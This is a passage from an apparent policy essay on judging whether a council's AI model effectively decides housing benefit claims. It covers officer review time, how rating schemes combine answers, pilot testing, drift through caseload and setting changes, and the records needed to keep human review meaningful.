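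If the council won't run an experiment, a second officer can decide a sample of refused claims again from the original documents, without seeing the model's output or the first decision. Suppose the second officer would have granted 12 out of 100. Some of those differences have nothing to do with the model, because officers also disagree with each other. If a second officer would also have granted 8 out of 100 claims refused before the model arrived, the model might account for the other four. But with samples this small, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. The council would need about 880 refusals from each period for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, so it should treat the result as a rough estimate and not as proof that the model has little influence.

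Mistaken refusals are severe and only partly reversible. If the rent is £700 a month and an appeal takes four months, the tenant could owe £2,800 by the time they win, and the landlord may already have started eviction proceedings. A mistaken grant is easier to correct, although the tenant may have to repay money they have spent. The more severe the possible mistake, the more evidence the council should have before it tells claimants that an officer makes the decision.

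So the model is in effect deciding the 40 closed claims. It probably decides many of the grants too, though with much less risk to tenants, and the council will be able to tell from the log whether it also decides refusals and reductions. The council could fix the closures by sending them to officers. Each officer would get two or three more files a day. At 15 minutes each, these would cut the time for an unfavourable recommendation from 20 minutes to about 17.5, which still looks sufficient if breaks are ignored. If breaks and phone calls take an hour a day, only 13.5 minutes remain, and the council would have to lower the target of 60 files.

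### Combining the answers

An average can hide the one feature that decides the outcome. Suppose an assessor rates five conditions from 0 (no concern) to 4 (serious concern). Four get 0 because the case reaches an officer, the evidence is available, the officer has full authority, and nothing discourages the officer from departing from the system's advice. The fifth gets 4 because there is no time to read the file. The average is only 0.8, even though no officer can review the claim properly. Canada's questionnaire is open to the same objection because it adds points from very different questions. Averaging over cases causes a similar problem. Officers see 96% of claims, but that doesn't help the people whose claims the website closed.

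Rating a system by its worst answer avoids this but puts too many systems in the top category. A system that gives very specific recommendations would get the worst rating even if officers always formed their own view before seeing them. Assessor errors add to the problem. If each of eight answers has an independent 5% chance of being a false alarm, about a third of harmless systems will get at least one. An organisation that puts nearly everything in its top category will have little attention left for the systems that belong there.

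A better rule bases the result only on whether the case reaches a reviewer in time and whether the reviewer has the evidence, time, authority and freedom to disagree. The worst answer should determine the result, but only for the cases it affects. A specific output, a high agreement rate or a missing explanation is a warning sign. Several of these signs together are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show that the system decides.

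Someone still has to decide how much time is enough. The council could time a few experienced officers as they decide files without the model. The resulting figure would be easier to defend than one taken from the budget.

Some laws and policies require a single label for the whole system. The council should then use the classification of the group that could suffer the most serious harm, even if that group is small. Here that group is the tenants whose claims are closed, because they are no better off than tenants whose claims are refused.

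### Before anyone has used the system

A council that is still choosing a supplier has no logs, so it should assume that officers will read little beyond the summary and will accept the recommendation unless something on the screen looks wrong. It can work out the available time from the number of claims and the staff it plans to employ, and should ignore any policy wording about careful review. If it doesn't know an answer, it should assume the worse one, which is the reverse of the Canadian rule.

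The council can replace most of its pessimistic assumptions with evidence quite cheaply, so they need not discourage it from buying useful tools. It could plant errors in some of the summaries for 200 closed files, give officers the files at the planned pace and count how many errors they catch. OMB exempts a pilot from its minimum practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency must still apply the practices where practicable.

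A good result in a pilot doesn't prove that officers will still be careful a year later. Officers in a pilot know that someone is watching, and they still remember how to decide a claim without the model. Canadian departments complete their questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, which is sensible but too early to catch changes in how people work. A provisional classification should therefore expire. Three months of normal use would give the council enough data to replace its assumptions.

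### How a system moves closer without new code

A rise in caseload is the simplest cause. If the council's officers go from 60 files a day to 80, the average time per file falls from eight minutes to six, and officers lose the time for careful reading first. Staff cuts have the same effect. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, says his agency no longer has the resources to keep a human in the loop. He wants AI tools to do the work "and then report back to us", with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. He was talking about IT and security, not decisions about benefits, but an office that loses a third of its caseworkers may well reach the same conclusion.

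Growing trust is harder to notice because nobody decides on it. Spatola, a social psychologist, found that people relied more over time on tools that give direct answers than on tools that support their own deliberation. When such a tool later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The council's tool gives direct answers, so officers could be least alert to its errors just when its good record has persuaded managers to stop checking.

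Changing a default setting can matter more than replacing the model. Suppose a manager who wants to clear a backlog changes a setting so that any draft letter still unopened after five days goes out automatically. This moves the tool from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale, even though officers still have full authority over every file and the model's recommendations haven't changed.

People may also start using an old score for a new purpose. The model might rate each claim's complexity so that managers can share out the difficult ones fairly. A year later, someone proposes that claims rated "simple" be decided without an officer. The rating may be good enough for dividing up work, where a mistake wastes half an hour of a colleague's time, but nobody has tested whether "simple" claims are safe to decide that way.

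OMB's definition of a significant modification covers this kind of change, since it includes changes to the conditions or context in which an agency uses AI if they meaningfully alter its impact and make earlier evaluations misleading. Canadian departments must update their assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. A heavier caseload changes neither the functionality nor the scope, so the department might not notice the effect until the next scheduled review.

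The council should reassess the tool every six months, and sooner if officers' caseloads rise by 10%, the share of refusals with opened documents falls, or anyone wants to use the output for something new. To notice these events, it has to keep records that many offices don't keep:

- files per officer per day, with the hours actually available for them
- time spent on each file, separately for favourable and unfavourable recommendations
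- which original documents the officer opened before deciding
- the model's summary and draft as the officer saw them, next to the final decision and reasons
- staff turnover, including how many officers have ever decided claims without the model
- dates of changes to targets, default settings and screen layout
- everyone who receives the output, and what they use it for
- appeals and their results, including claims closed as incomplete

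These records are more informative together than separately. If officers' agreement with the model rises from 85% to 95%, the model may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking. If they also open half as many documents as before, it becomes much more likely that they have stopped checking. Time logs need particular care, because officers who know that managers look at them can leave a file open without working on it. The logs are best used to check the council's staffing rather than individual officers.

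The most useful comparison is between the AI's draft and the final decision, but it becomes impossible if the organisation deletes its drafts. For US agencies, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. AI output that an agency saves and uses for official business probably is one. But some records count as "intermediary", and agencies may destroy those once the next record exists. If an agency classed draft recommendations as intermediary, it could lawfully delete each one as soon as the decision letter was final. Nobody could then tell whether its officers had rewritten the drafts or signed them unchanged.
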